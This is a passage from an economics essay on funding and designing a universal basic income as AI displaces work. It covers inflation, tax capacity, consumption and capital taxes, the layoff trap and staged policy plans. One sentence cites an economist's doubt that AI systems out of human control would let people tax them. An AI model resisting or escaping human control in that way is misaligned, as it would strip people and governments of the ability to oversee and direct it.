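His condition is hard to meet if the state creates new money for the cheques. Suppose people spend $100 a year on 100 units of output, so the average price is $1. If the state prints $50 and hands it out, spending rises to $150, and output has to grow by 50 per cent that year to keep prices steady. The first $50 keeps circulating, so another $50 the next year takes spending to $200, and output has to grow by a further third. If the state printed $50 every year and output grew by only 10 per cent a year, prices would be 88 per cent higher after three years.

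If the state raises the $50 in tax instead, spending stays at about $100 and growing output pushes prices down. ECAEF argues that universal payments would cause classic inflation because they put more money in consumers' hands, but it does not distinguish printed money from taxed money. Taxing the rich to pay the poor may still raise spending somewhat, because poor households save less of what they receive.

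Average prices are also a poor guide to whether a particular family can pay its bills. The two households in the table spent $230,000 between them before the change and would need $114,000 for the same things afterwards, so a price index covering both would fall by half. A central bank could prevent this by creating enough money to return the index to its old level. All the new prices would then double, and the poor household's rent would be three times what it was at the start. Official inflation would still be zero, because cheaper goods such as television sets would offset the higher rent in the index. If incomes had doubled too, the household would be no worse off than before the central bank acted. Musk could be right about inflation while many people living only on a fixed payment still could not afford a home.

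### Why earlier abundance did not end poverty

In 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, asked why a hundredfold rise in productivity since the time when most people farmed had not already ended poverty. A common answer is that it has, because people now called poor have clothes and telephones that no medieval king could have bought. Yudkowsky replied with an imaginary country, Anoxistan, where everyone has free food and a home of 1,000 square metres, but the air is mostly carbon dioxide and people have to buy oxygen. The poorest work 60 hours a week for abusive bosses to afford it, and take shallow breaths so that their children can have more. They own far more than a hunter-gatherer, but would envy anyone who could breathe for free.

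Yudkowsky argues that lacking a single necessity is enough to make a person poor, however cheap everything else becomes. Poverty here means being desperate enough to accept painful or humiliating work to get by. He suspects that some force keeps restoring poverty and would undo a universal income as well. He guesses that landlords in San Francisco might raise rents by the amount of the payment, colleges might charge more for degrees, and towns might collect more in fines, but he admits that he does not understand the force as a whole.

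Burkhauser, Corinth and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Success of the War on Poverty Since 1963*, provide the best evidence against the idea that some mysterious force cancels gains against poverty. The official American poverty rate fell from 19.5 per cent in 1963 to 10.5 per cent in 2019. Using a fuller measure of income and a poverty line that rises only with inflation, they find that it fell to 1.6 per cent. Median income more than doubled after inflation, and government transfers and tax benefits grew. Burkhauser and Corinth (2026), in *Poverty and Dependency in the United States*, note that one study of consumption also found a fall in poverty of more than 90 per cent, while another found a smaller but still large fall.

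Anoxistan would also pass this test, because a poverty line set before oxygen became scarce would not include the cost of oxygen. When Burkhauser and colleagues instead use a line that rises with other people's incomes, American poverty falls only from 19.5 to 16.0 per cent. But that measure can count people as poor who lack nothing they need. Neither measure shows whether someone has to put up with a cruel boss to pay the rent.

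Readers also questioned the essay's picture of 60-hour weeks. Americans work about 1,760 hours a year, down from roughly 2,000 in 1950, and the best-paid tenth work over four hours a week longer than the worst-paid tenth. So long hours are a poor sign of poverty in the United States today, though people who work short weeks for low pay can be desperate too.

Several readers answered Yudkowsky with an older argument from Henry George, whose land tax Altman borrows. George held that the gains from progress go to whoever owns the land, because everyone needs somewhere to live and work. This would explain the San Francisco case without any mysterious force. It would also mean that a universal income does less good where builders cannot add homes, because much of it ends up with landlords.

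## Whether a state could raise the money

Governments would have to fund a universal payment, and they now collect much of their revenue from wages. In recent years the individual income tax has supplied about half of US federal revenue, payroll taxes about a third and the corporate income tax roughly a tenth. If two-thirds of the individual income tax comes from wages and the rest from profits, dividends and capital gains, then about $67 of every $100 in federal revenue comes from people's pay. If half of all pay disappeared and nothing else changed, federal revenue would fall by about a third at a time when many more people needed support.

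### Revenue as the labour share falls

In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) calculate the most that a tax on wages could raise. If workers receive a share *s* of output, the tax can raise at most *s* / (1 + *εs*) of output, where *ε* measures how much people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. If *ε* is 0.5, the maximum is 46 per cent of output when workers receive 60 per cent of output. It falls to 9.5 per cent when they receive 10 per cent, and the state would have to take 95 per cent of wages to raise that much. American governments at all levels now collect about 25 per cent of output.

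If output rose tenfold during that fall in the labour share, total wages would still rise by two-thirds, and an unchanged tax on them would bring in more money. That would pay for the goods and services the state buys today, provided their prices did not rise much.

Cost disease makes a basic income harder to fund, since public services employ many nurses and teachers, whose pay tends to rise with wages elsewhere even when their productivity does not. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) model the 27 countries of the European Union, most of which tax labour more heavily than capital. If a state takes 30 cents of each euro of wages and 20 cents of each euro of profit, it loses revenue worth 1 per cent of national income when a tenth of national income moves from wages to profits. In their main scenario, machines take over another 5 per cent of tasks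 in private business and 2.5 per cent in public services. Output grows by 12 per cent, yet budget deficits widen by nearly 1 per cent of output if tax rates stay the same and public services keep pace with demand. If governments froze public services at today's level, deficits would shrink by 1.5 per cent of output.

This scenario is far milder than AGI and includes no new payment to people who lose their jobs. It shows that a state can grow richer through automation and still struggle to pay for its existing commitments.

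### How productive AI would have to be

Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, estimates how productive AI must become before the state could use income from it to pay every American adult $12,000 a year, which costs about 11 per cent of GDP. His model has tasks that machines do and tasks that people do. The owners of the machines receive this share of national income:

*R* = (*γa*)^(1/*σ*) × (*Ak*)^(−(1 − *σ*)/*σ*)

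Here *γ* is the productivity of AI on the tasks that machines can do, relative to a value of 1 for machines before AI. The share of tasks that machines can do is *a*, the general level of technology is *A*, and *k* is the value of capital divided by yearly output. As before, *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, here between machine work and human work.

Operating costs, such as computing, energy and safety work, use up a fraction *c* of the owners' income. The state then captures a fraction *Θ* of what is left, through taxes or ownership. To pay a transfer equal to a share *b* of GDP, it needs *Θ*(1 − *c*)*R* to be at least *b*. If *R*₁ is the owners' share when *γ* is 1, solving for *γ* gives the threshold:

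*γ** = (*b* / (*Θ*(1 − *c*)*R*₁))^*σ*

Nayebi's main estimates for the United States are that machines can do 42 per cent of tasks, that costs use up 60 per cent of the income and that *σ* is 0.66. He assumes the state captures 14.5 per cent of what is left, which is the effective federal tax rate on corporate profits. *R*₁ is then about 14 per cent. Costs leave 40 per cent of that, and the state collects 14.5 per cent of the remainder, or 0.8 per cent of GDP. A transfer of 11 per cent of GDP needs about 13.5 times as much. Raising 13.5 to the power 0.66 gives 5.6, so AI would have to be 5.6 times as productive as today's automation. If the state captured a third of the income after costs, the threshold would fall to 3.2.

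The table also shows a smaller transfer of 5 per cent of GDP, which would pay each adult about $450 a month. The right-hand column is a new calculation from Nayebi's budget condition.

| Public capture | Transfer, share of GDP | AI productivity needed | Share of national income the machines' owners must receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.5% | 11% | 5.6 | 190% |
| 33% | 11% | 3.2 | 83% |
| 14.5% | 5% | 3.3 | 86% |
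| 33% | 5% | 1.9 | 38% |

The top row is impossible, because owners cannot receive more than the whole of national income. The formula produces it because Nayebi assumes that the ratio of capital to output stays fixed as *γ* rises, which means owners already receive everything when *γ* reaches about 3.6. At a capture rate of 14.5 per cent, the state can collect at most 5.8 per cent of GDP, however good AI becomes. To pay out 11 per cent of GDP, it would need a capture rate of at least 27.5 per cent. Of the six national tax rates Nayebi compares, only Japan's, at 29.7 per cent, is that high.

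This strengthens his main conclusion, that governments should improve their ability to tax or own AI before the profits arrive, but weakens his claim that a country can make up for low capture by waiting for better AI. The thresholds are also a poor guide to how capable AI models must become. In his equation for output, a higher *γ* with the same machines and workers raises the owners' share but lowers total output, whereas better technology would normally be expected to raise it.

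Nayebi does not count new jobs, companies that move profits abroad, or differences between households. He also leaves out the rest of the budget. The corporate tax already pays for existing programmes, so using it for a new transfer would leave a shortfall elsewhere, and he does not count the revenue lost as wages shrink. On the other hand, the state can tax the 60 per cent that goes on costs, because what an AI company pays for chips and electricity becomes income for other businesses. The model also leaves out a tax on spending, which could raise more than any tax on AI companies.

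### Taxing spending instead of wages

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes once wages shrink, for as long as people still do most of the spending. People pay a tax on spending wherever their money comes from. With a 25 per cent tax, someone with $100 can buy goods worth $80, just as if the state had taken $20 of their wages or savings. As long as the rate stays the same, the tax gives people no reason to spend now instead of saving, so it does not discourage investment.

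The two economists calculate that a consumption tax of about 37.5 per cent could replace every existing American tax, since consumption is about two-thirds of income. By the same method, a transfer of 11 per cent of GDP would add 16.5 percentage points, for a total of 54 per cent. That is twice Hungary's 27 per cent value-added tax, the highest standard rate in Europe. An adult who spends less than about $73,000 a year would pay less through the extra 16.5 points than the $12,000 they received. The money therefore exists even in today's economy, though many sales would go unreported under a tax this high.

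Matthew Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, thinks a shift to taxing consumption would be a smaller change than it seems. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), he points out that most rich countries already have a value-added tax, and that Americans can deduct many kinds of saving from their taxable income, which makes their income tax resemble a tax on spending.

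A consumption tax works less well if a few owners receive most of the income, because they will spend little of it. If consumption fell from two-thirds of GDP to one-third, the 54 per cent rate would have to double to 108 per cent to raise the same revenue. An owner who reinvests almost everything may never pay much tax, and their heirs may not either.

### Taxes on profits, land and machines

A profits tax can avoid discouraging investment if companies may deduct the whole cost of a machine when they buy it. Suppose the interest rate is 5 per cent and the tax rate is 40 per cent. A company buys a robot for $100 and saves $40 in tax, so the robot costs it $60. If the robot brings in $105 a year later, the company keeps $63, which is still a 5 per cent return. If the robot brings in $150 because the company has no competitors, the company keeps $90 and the state collects $60. The $40 the state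 gave up would have grown to $42 with interest, so the state gains $18, which is 40 per cent of the $45 the robot earned above the normal return.

Economists call that extra $45 a rent, meaning income beyond what it takes to make the investment worthwhile. Korinek and Lockwood would tax rents heavily, because the company would have bought the robot anyway. But rents are hard to tell from the reward for a risky bet that paid off. The state would also have to offset losses at the same rate as it taxes gains, or it would discourage risky projects.

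A tax on rents would bring in little if many companies sold equally good models, since customers would then get most of the gains. Nayebi warns governments that break up AI monopolies to have another source of revenue ready.

The table compares the main taxes, assuming that income moves from workers to owners.

| Tax on | Revenue | How owners might avoid it | Harm to investment |
|---|---|---|---|
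| Profits | Grows with profits, but loss-making companies pay nothing | Report the profits in a low-tax country | Small if companies can deduct investment at once |
| Capital gains | Grows with share prices, but comes in only when owners sell | Keep the shares and borrow against them | Moderate, since saving pays less |
| Consumption | Very large while people do most of the spending | Buy abroad or off the books | Small |
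| Land | Small at first | Difficult, since land cannot move | Almost none |
| Compute | Grows with the number of data centres | Build the next data centre abroad | Large |
| Tokens, the units of text that AI models process | Highest early on, then fades | Sell AI as part of another product | Small if companies' own use is exempt |

A land tax does the least economic damage, but Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of national income. Even a tax that took all of it would pay for less than half of an 11 per cent transfer. If robots make everything except land cheap, land may earn much more. Assessors would then have to separate the value of a plot from the value of the building on it, which is difficult in a city.

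Korinek and Lockwood also distinguish between consuming AI services and investing in AI. They would tax a family that pays a robot to clean its home, much as a sales tax covers other services. They would not tax a factory's robots or a company's tokens, because that would raise the price of everything those companies produce. They would therefore mostly wait to tax compute and robots until AI systems, or a few owners who already have all they want, reinvest nearly everything they earn. At that point, a tax on human spending would miss most of the economy.

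They compare taxing AI capital in that situation to harvesting a tree that is still growing. Suppose AI-owned capital is worth 100 and grows by 20 per cent a year before tax. A yearly tax of 4 per cent, taken after that growth, raises 4.8 in the first year, while a tax of 15 per cent raises 18. But the capital then grows by about 15 per cent a year under the lower tax and 2 per cent under the higher one, so the lower tax raises more from the twelfth year. In the simplest version of their model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often estimated at around 4 per cent. With different assumptions about how people value future consumption, it rises to about 11 per cent.

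Weinzierl doubts that this case makes sense if AI systems are out of human control, since they would have little reason to let people tax them.

### Who pays for the transfer, and how it keeps up

As the example of five adults showed, an equal payment reduces inequality mainly through the tax that funds it. In the earlier economy of ten households, after AGI and tenfold growth, each household earned 5 from work, the one that owned the capital received another 950 from it, and paying everyone 5 cost 50. If the state raises the 50 by taxing wages, it has to take all wages, and every household gets back what it paid. If the state taxes capital income at about 5 per cent, the nine poorer households end up with 10 each. If it taxes spending, and every household spends all it has earned, they end up with about 9.75.

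In Growiec and colleagues' model, too, a payment funded by a tax on capital reduces inequality more than one funded by a tax on consumption, which also falls on workers. If the state used the capital tax to subsidise AI instead of paying people, inequality would rise.

In a growing economy, a fixed payment gradually becomes trivial. If capital income in the ten-household economy grew by 10 per cent a year, it would rise from 950 to nearly ten times that in 24 years. Paying each household 5 would then cost the owner only about half a per cent of that income. If the state instead kept the tax rate at 5.3 per cent and shared out the proceeds, each payment would reach about 49.

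Growiec and colleagues therefore recommend tying a universal income to capital income. Linking it to prices would preserve only what it can buy today, and linking it to wages would be worse if wages collapsed. Linking it to total output would work once nearly all income came from capital, but not while capital's share was still rising. If that share rose from 50 to 95 per cent, capital income would almost double relative to output, and a payment tied to output would fall behind.

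Governments will be tempted to choose a less generous rule. Bastani and colleagues find that keeping cash benefits fixed in real terms, or tying them to wages, would save European governments more than enough to cover the wider deficits in their scenarios, because benefits would grow more slowly than the economy. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for a universal income to grow slowly too. A payment tied to capital income would also fall in a slump, as the payout from a public fund would.

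The choice of tax affects how long the money lasts. Growiec and colleagues find that a tax on AI services, such as a token tax, could greatly reduce inequality at first, because a few companies own most of the software. Its effect then fades as software's share of income shrinks. In the earlier example, where the owners of the machines received 196 and the owners of the AI software almost 2, a 20 per cent tax would raise 39 from the machines and 0.4 from the software.

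The same three economists give a different reason to tax AI while office workers still have jobs. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), they find that a tax becomes worthwhile once AI has pushed office workers' pay down so far that they consider switching to manual jobs. Before that point, subsidising AI is better in their model. The tax slows the fall in office pay, so it can be useful even if it raises little money. Adding a universal income does not change the result.

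### A worldwide tax on capital

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that after full automation only a worldwide, steeply progressive tax on capital or its income could stop inequality from becoming extreme, unless the rich became unusually generous. It starts from Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013), which argued that the rich pull further ahead because they save more and earn higher returns.

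Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because saving by the rich limited its own effect on inequality. When owners buy more hammers than workers can use, each hammer earns less and each worker earns more. Robots that operate themselves would remove that limit. Even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel expect a Gini coefficient for income of around 0.95. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

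In practice large fortunes earn higher returns, partly because their owners can buy into private companies closed to small savers. At 5 per cent a year, $1 million grows to $11.5 million in 50 years, while at 8 per cent it grows to $46.9 million. A progressive tax could close that gap by taking a larger percentage of the larger fortune.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a labour share of zero is an extreme case, requiring either machines that can replace people perfectly in every task or capital that keeps earning enough to attract new investment however much of it exists. Shortages of land or energy could reduce the return on capital. Rapid progress also makes chips obsolete sooner, so each chip has to earn back its cost faster. He finds it plausible that capital's share could rise to 60 or 70 per cent, with workers still receiving the rest.

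In that case, he argues, a tax on capital hurts workers. Suppose savers will invest only if they earn 4 per cent a year after tax. With a 50 per cent tax, a machine has to earn 8 per cent before tax, so investors build fewer of them. Workers with fewer machines produce less and earn less. The damage is greater if investors can easily put their money elsewhere, and AI may make that easier.

Much of this dispute is about timing. Trammell and Patel propose the tax for a world in which capital no longer raises wages, and Albrecht's objection is much weaker there. While workers still receive a large part of national income, as they do now, his warning applies, and taxes on land, rents or spending would be safer for wages. A state could design a capital tax before full automation, but raising it sharply too early could cut the pay of the people it is meant to help.

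Weinzierl is less worried about lost investment. He thinks that if AI produces abundance, losing some growth matters little, and taxing owners may persuade everyone else that the system is fair. He notes that most countries already tax dividends, interest and company profits, although standard theory advises against taxing ordinary returns on saving.

### When capital leaves

A country that taxes capital when others do not may lose both the investment and the revenue. Suppose a data centre would earn 8 per cent a year in one country and 7 per cent in another. If the first country taxes the return at 25 per cent and the second does not tax it, the investor gets 6 per cent in the first and 7 per cent in the second, so builds in the second. If the second country had to tax the return at 15 per cent or more, the investor would get at most 5.95 per cent there and would build in the first.

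A company can move its profits abroad without moving its machines. It can register its AI model in a low-tax country and charge its subsidiaries elsewhere such large fees to use it that they report almost no profit. Nayebi recommends taxing these payments as they leave the country and requiring companies to disclose their contracts for cloud computing and AI. A minimum tax agreed between countries would also reduce the benefit of moving profits, but each country has a reason to stay out of the agreement, since it could then attract companies that the others tax.

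Taxes on consumption and land are harder to escape, because they depend on where the customer lives and where the land is. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal, similar to Altman's, to base companies' contributions to a public fund on their sales in the country. They also describe a plan by Larsen and others under which countries would cap the number of robots and AI chips, auction permits to build them and share the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Counting robots is easier than tracing profits, but a country that refused to join could build as many as it liked, so the plan needs more international cooperation than an ordinary tax.

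### AI companies that still lose money

A tax on AI profits would raise little from the leading AI developers today. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter but had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit the previous quarter. OpenAI was not profitable in June, when Sanders introduced his bill. Growiec and colleagues suspect that AI companies are charging low prices to grow quickly. If so, their customers now receive much of the benefit, and profits may come later, when companies can raise prices.

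A tax on sales would raise money even from a company with no profit. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so a 10 per cent tax would bring in $6.8 billion a year, or about $25 for each American adult. The company would either raise its prices or lose more money. A 10 per cent tax would fund $1,000 a month for every adult only if AI companies had sales of about $32 trillion a year, roughly the size of the American economy.

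American companies can deduct past losses from later profits, which may also delay the revenue from a profits tax. Chipmakers and cloud companies that sell to AI developers may owe tax much sooner, so a tax on all corporate profits would raise more in the early years than one on only the companies that build AI models.

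## The gap between lost jobs and shared gains

Workers may lose their jobs years before AI has raised output and tax revenue enough to support them, a case Amodei leaves out of his argument for income support. An insurer can dismiss its claims department in a month, but building the robots and power stations that would make the country much richer would take far longer. Governments would then have to help people with roughly today's tax base.

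### Ten per cent unemployment with ordinary growth

Suppose a country has a labour force of 100 people, 96 of whom have jobs. They produce goods worth 100 a year, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to profits. Each year AI takes over the work of three people and does it exactly as well as they did. On average, half of those people find new jobs, in which they earn and produce half as much as before, and the rest stay unemployed. The state taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 20 per cent. The table's figures are rounded and leave out the growth that would have happened without AI.

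| Year | Unemployment | Output | Wages | Profits | Tax revenue | Cost of paying the newly unemployed half their old wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 100 | 60 | 40 | 26.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.5% | 100.8 | 58.6 | 42.2 | 26.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 7% | 101.6 | 57.2 | 44.4 | 26.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 8.5% | 102.3 | 55.8 | 46.6 | 26.0 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 10% | 103.1 | 54.4 | 48.8 | 26.1 | 1.9 |

In this scenario, replacing workers adds nothing to output, because AI makes only what they used to make. Output rises slightly because some of them find other work. If the economy would otherwise have grown by 2 per cent a year, it now grows by 2.8 per cent, which looks like an ordinary good year. Revenue barely changes, so the state has no new money for modest unemployment benefits, let alone for $12,000 a year for every adult, which would cost about 11 per cent of GDP. Altman's plan would not help much, since its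 full tax would not apply until GDP had grown by 50 per cent.

The example uses a pessimistic assumption about output. AI might let companies make far more, and then growth could outpace job losses. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* presents a model in which that happens. In its middle scenario, American GDP in 2030 is 8.3 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, while unemployment is 4.6 per cent instead of 3.8. But Fortune (2026) points out that the model calculates GDP from what companies can produce and does not account for whether people can afford to buy it.

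### Why companies might automate too much

Mureithi warns that households with less income spend less, so businesses lose customers even as they become able to produce more. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) explain why companies that foresee this would still replace workers. A company that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving but loses only a small part of that worker's spending, while its competitors lose the rest.

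Suppose seven identical companies each have 1,000 jobs. A job costs $100 a day if a person does it and $30 if AI does. People who lose their jobs recover 30 per cent of their pay through new work or benefits, and workers spend half their income on these companies' products. Each replacement therefore cuts someone's income by $70 a day and the companies' combined sales by $35, or $5 for each company. The cost of fitting AI into a company rises steadily from nothing for the easiest job to $100 a day for the hardest. These proportions come from the paper.

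A company that replaces one more worker saves $70 a day and loses $5 of its own sales. It therefore keeps replacing workers until the next job costs $65 a day to automate, which happens at 650 jobs. If the seven companies decided together, they would count the full $35 in sales that they lose between them and stop at 350 jobs.

| Each company, per day | 350 jobs automated | 650 jobs automated |
|---|---|---|
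| Wages saved, after paying for AI | $24,500 | $45,500 |
| Cost of fitting AI into the company | $6,125 | $21,125 |
| Sales lost | $12,250 | $22,750 |
| Gain in profit | $6,125 | $1,625 |
| Income of its original workers, $100,000 before AI | $75,500 | $54,500 |

Owners and workers would both be better off if each company automated 350 jobs. But if only one company stopped there, it would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs, and it would give up the savings from automating more. An agreement to hold back would fail because each company would still save money by breaking it, and companies cannot easily check how much a rival has automated. More competition makes the problem worse. With hundreds of companies, each would automate about 700 jobs, and the gain in profit would vanish.

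The paper's example of a company that anticipated the change is Block, a payments business. Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and its head, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

### Which policies change the decision

If the state pays everyone a flat sum, people spend part of it and each company's sales rise by, say, $10,000 a day, whether or not the company replaces its next worker. Replacing that worker still saves $70 and loses $5 in sales, so the company still automates 650 jobs. A 40 per cent tax on profits doesn't reduce automation either, because a replacement that adds $10 to profit before tax still adds $6 after it.

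A charge of $30 a day on each automated job does change the decision. The next replacement brings the company $70 minus $30 minus $5, or $35, and the company stops at 350 replacements. The $30 equals the sales that the other six companies lose from each replacement. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the harm they impose on others.

Giving workers a share of their company's profits helps only a little. Even if they received all the profits, each company would still automate about 610 jobs. Payments only to people who have lost their jobs help more. If those people recovered 60 per cent of their pay instead of 30, each replacement would reduce sales by only $20. Companies would automate about 670 jobs if they acted separately, slightly more than at 30 per cent, and 500 if they acted together, so the gap would shrink from 300 jobs to about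 170.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not claim that their result applies to every kind of UBI, and they note that a flat payment still raises living standards. How well a UBI supports spending when workers lose their jobs depends largely on how the state funds it. If a tax on wages pays for the UBI, a worker who loses a job keeps the payment and stops paying the tax. If the state makes up the lost revenue by taxing owners or borrowing, the UBI supports spending much as a benefit for the unemployed does. If the state cuts everyone's payment instead, that support disappears.

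The basic version of the model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the companies' products. If they spent as freely as workers do, money that moved from wages to profits would return as sales and the problem would largely disappear. The problem also depends on laid-off workers not recovering their old pay. If they moved to better jobs, replacing them would raise sales, and companies would automate too little. According to the paper, this is unlikely because workers in past mass layoffs lost earnings for years. The model has no central bank to cut interest rates when spending falls. It also measures income in money, so it understates what people gain when AI makes goods cheaper.

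Officials would also struggle to collect a charge on automated jobs. They could use payroll records and AI purchases, but a new company that never employed accountants has no lost accounting jobs to count. A token tax is easier to administer. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) includes a proposal from Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo for a 10 per cent surcharge on what AI providers charge for tokens. In the example, that would add $3 a day to AI that costs $30, a tenth of the charge needed. A fixed charge per token could instead become too high. Critics say token prices have fallen about two-hundredfold a year, so a $1 tax on tokens that cost $10 would soon be 20 times their price.

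Either version would also tax AI that helps a nurse keep better notes, and Korinek and Lockwood would exempt companies' own use of AI altogether. Their advice suits an economy in which displaced workers find other jobs and somebody buys the extra output, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe one in which that doesn't happen quickly enough.

### Plans that depend on how bad things get

Anthropic (2026), in the framework that accompanied Amodei's June essay, set out a staged plan for the United States that uses the unemployment rate as the main signal for moving from one stage to the next.

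| Unemployment | Main measures | Income for people without work |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, tax credits for keeping staff, training grants | Existing unemployment insurance |
| About 10% | Rules or incentives that slow layoffs, help for the worst-hit industries | Longer unemployment insurance, then monthly payments for people who have used it up or cannot find a first job |
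| Above any past peak | New taxes, perhaps on capital gains, spending or AI use | Benefits that move towards the same amount for everyone, and possibly a UBI |

Anthropic's plan includes UBI only at the last stage, as one of several options, and Anthropic says it is not ready to recommend specific policies for that stage. But the plan would bring the country close to a basic income by then. When unemployment lasts for years, it becomes hard to justify paying a former lawyer far more than a former waiter, so the plan would gradually replace benefits based on old wages with a common minimum.

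At 10 per cent unemployment, Anthropic would support government limits on the pace of layoffs, provided they covered every company. It reasons that a company which slows down alone loses its market to the others, and *The AI Layoff Trap* makes a similar argument. Anthropic also admits that measures that tie income to a job could do harm if most jobs disappear for good, and it expects to phase some of them out.

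The unemployment rate may be a late signal. In a summary this autumn of his paper with Andrew Koh and Shane Legg, Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, wrote that AI will probably affect wages before employment. A country could then stay at the first stage while people kept their jobs on much lower pay. Anthropic therefore wants governments to watch wages and the labour share as well, but these measures give false alarms. A rule that raised benefits when the labour share hit a record low would have raised them in 2026, when unemployment was only a little above 4 per cent.

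*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) judges eleven policies by whether they leave people with agency and democratic power, protect people's welfare, would work in very different futures, and are feasible for governments to carry out. The DeepMind Institute, an essay forum that Google DeepMind launched in September, hosts the assessment but says its essays should not be read as Google's official view (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

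Policies that are feasible now may not work after AGI. Tax credits for keeping staff could be introduced today but would be useless once companies need hardly any staff. A generous UBI could work then but would be hard to fund now. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind research paper, compares 24 measures using an automated evaluation by several software agents. It recommends a phased plan built around a negative income tax, not a UBI. Its ranking is a structured judgement, since nobody has tried these policies in an economy with AGI.

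The choice makes sense for a government that does not know how many jobs will be lost. Under the London School of Economics scheme, a single person earning $60,000 would get nothing, but would be entitled to $16,989 a year after losing that job, without any new law. The cost stays low while most people have work and rises automatically if they lose it.

### Help for people who lose work, or for everyone

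The next table compares one year of support from wage insurance that covers the whole fall in pay, unemployment insurance that pays half the old wage, and a UBI of $12,000. Real schemes are usually less generous, and Anthropic would cap wage insurance and limit how long it lasts.

| | Wage insurance | Unemployment insurance | UBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from an $80,000 job to a $50,000 job | $30,000 | 0 | $12,000 |
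| Loses an $80,000 job and finds nothing | 0 | $40,000 | $12,000 |
| Leaves university and never finds a first job | 0 | 0 | $12,000 |
| Keeps an $80,000 job | 0 | 0 | $12,000 |

The targeted schemes give people who lose work far more than a UBI would, and cost far less. In the year-by-year example, paying the newly unemployed half their old wage costs 1.9 per cent of the original output, about a sixth of the cost of the UBI. But these schemes miss the graduate who has not yet found work, and early evidence of slower hiring among young people suggests that graduates may be affected first. Anthropic's monthly payments would cover graduates only after a documented job search.

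Anthropic finds evidence of varying strength for all three of its main alternatives to an early UBI. American research suggests that wage insurance gets people back to work and pays for itself through lower benefit spending and higher tax revenue, but Canadian and German studies are less encouraging. Longer unemployment insurance during the Great Recession and the pandemic did little to discourage people from looking for work, and it helped families keep buying essentials. When it ran out, their spending dropped sharply. Tax credits for keeping staff can save jobs during a shock, but they can also prop up unproductive companies and invite fraud.

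Most of this evidence comes from periods when jobs eventually returned. Wage insurance pays people who take a worse job, so it works only if such jobs exist. A tax credit helps a company keep a worker through a bad year, but it becomes a permanent subsidy if AI can do the job from then on. These schemes are better than an early UBI for a slow or temporary loss of work, but they become less useful as the loss spreads.

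### Starting small

Supporters of an early UBI can answer that governments should not build a payment system in the middle of a crisis. During the pandemic, many American states ran their unemployment insurance on old computer systems that could not handle the number of claims. According to Anthropic, those states took months to start emergency payments and paid out billions of dollars improperly. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) reports on 26 games in which participants managed severe economic disruption from AI. The participants also concluded that governments need to prepare in advance, though the games are only evidence of what players think they would need.

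A universal payment of $100 a month to every American adult would cost about $324 billion a year. The government would have to find everyone, confirm their identities and learn where to send the money. After that, Congress could raise the payment to $500 by changing one number, and there would be no new claims to process because people who lost their jobs would already be receiving it.

This readiness is expensive while few people need the money. The same $324 billion would give $40,000 each to about 8 million people who had lost their jobs. Borrowing it would add to an already large deficit. In Wossnig's simulations, a state that promises a universal income without enough tax revenue falls into runaway debt, because its interest payments grow faster than the economy.

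A government could get much of the benefit without paying everyone monthly. Anthropic recommends investing now in systems for identity checks, payments and faster unemployment claims, which any later programme could use. Officials could test these systems by sending every adult one small payment. At $50 each, the payments would cost about $13.5 billion, and officials would learn whom the systems had missed.

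## Whether those who control the machines would keep paying

If Congress can raise a universal payment by changing one number, it can cut the payment the same way. Governments could cut schools and pensions too, but they have strong reasons not to, because workers earn the money that governments tax, make what companies sell, and can strike, vote or refuse to fight. If machines did nearly all the work, people would depend on the payments, but a government that stopped them would lose little revenue and might have little to fear.

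### Why governments and employers invest in people

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, assume that governments and companies look after people out of self-interest, not kindness. People bring them money, as taxpayers or employees, or can threaten their power, at elections or in a revolt. A government funded by taxes gets richer when its citizens do, so it builds schools and roads and keeps its courts honest. Software companies that could not replace their engineers gave them high salaries, shares and free meals.

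A government that lives on oil has less reason to educate its people, because it can sell the oil whether or not they can read. Drago and Laine expect AGI to put every government and large company in that position. Parents might still want human teachers, but a government that got its money from AI companies would gain no revenue by educating future workers, so it would have less reason to pay for schools.

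The Intelligence Curse explains why Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken ordinary people more than oil does. Oil states have a reason to develop other industries because their wells will run dry, and they still need soldiers and officials. AI would not run out, and it could do the work of soldiers and officials too. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, whereas oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

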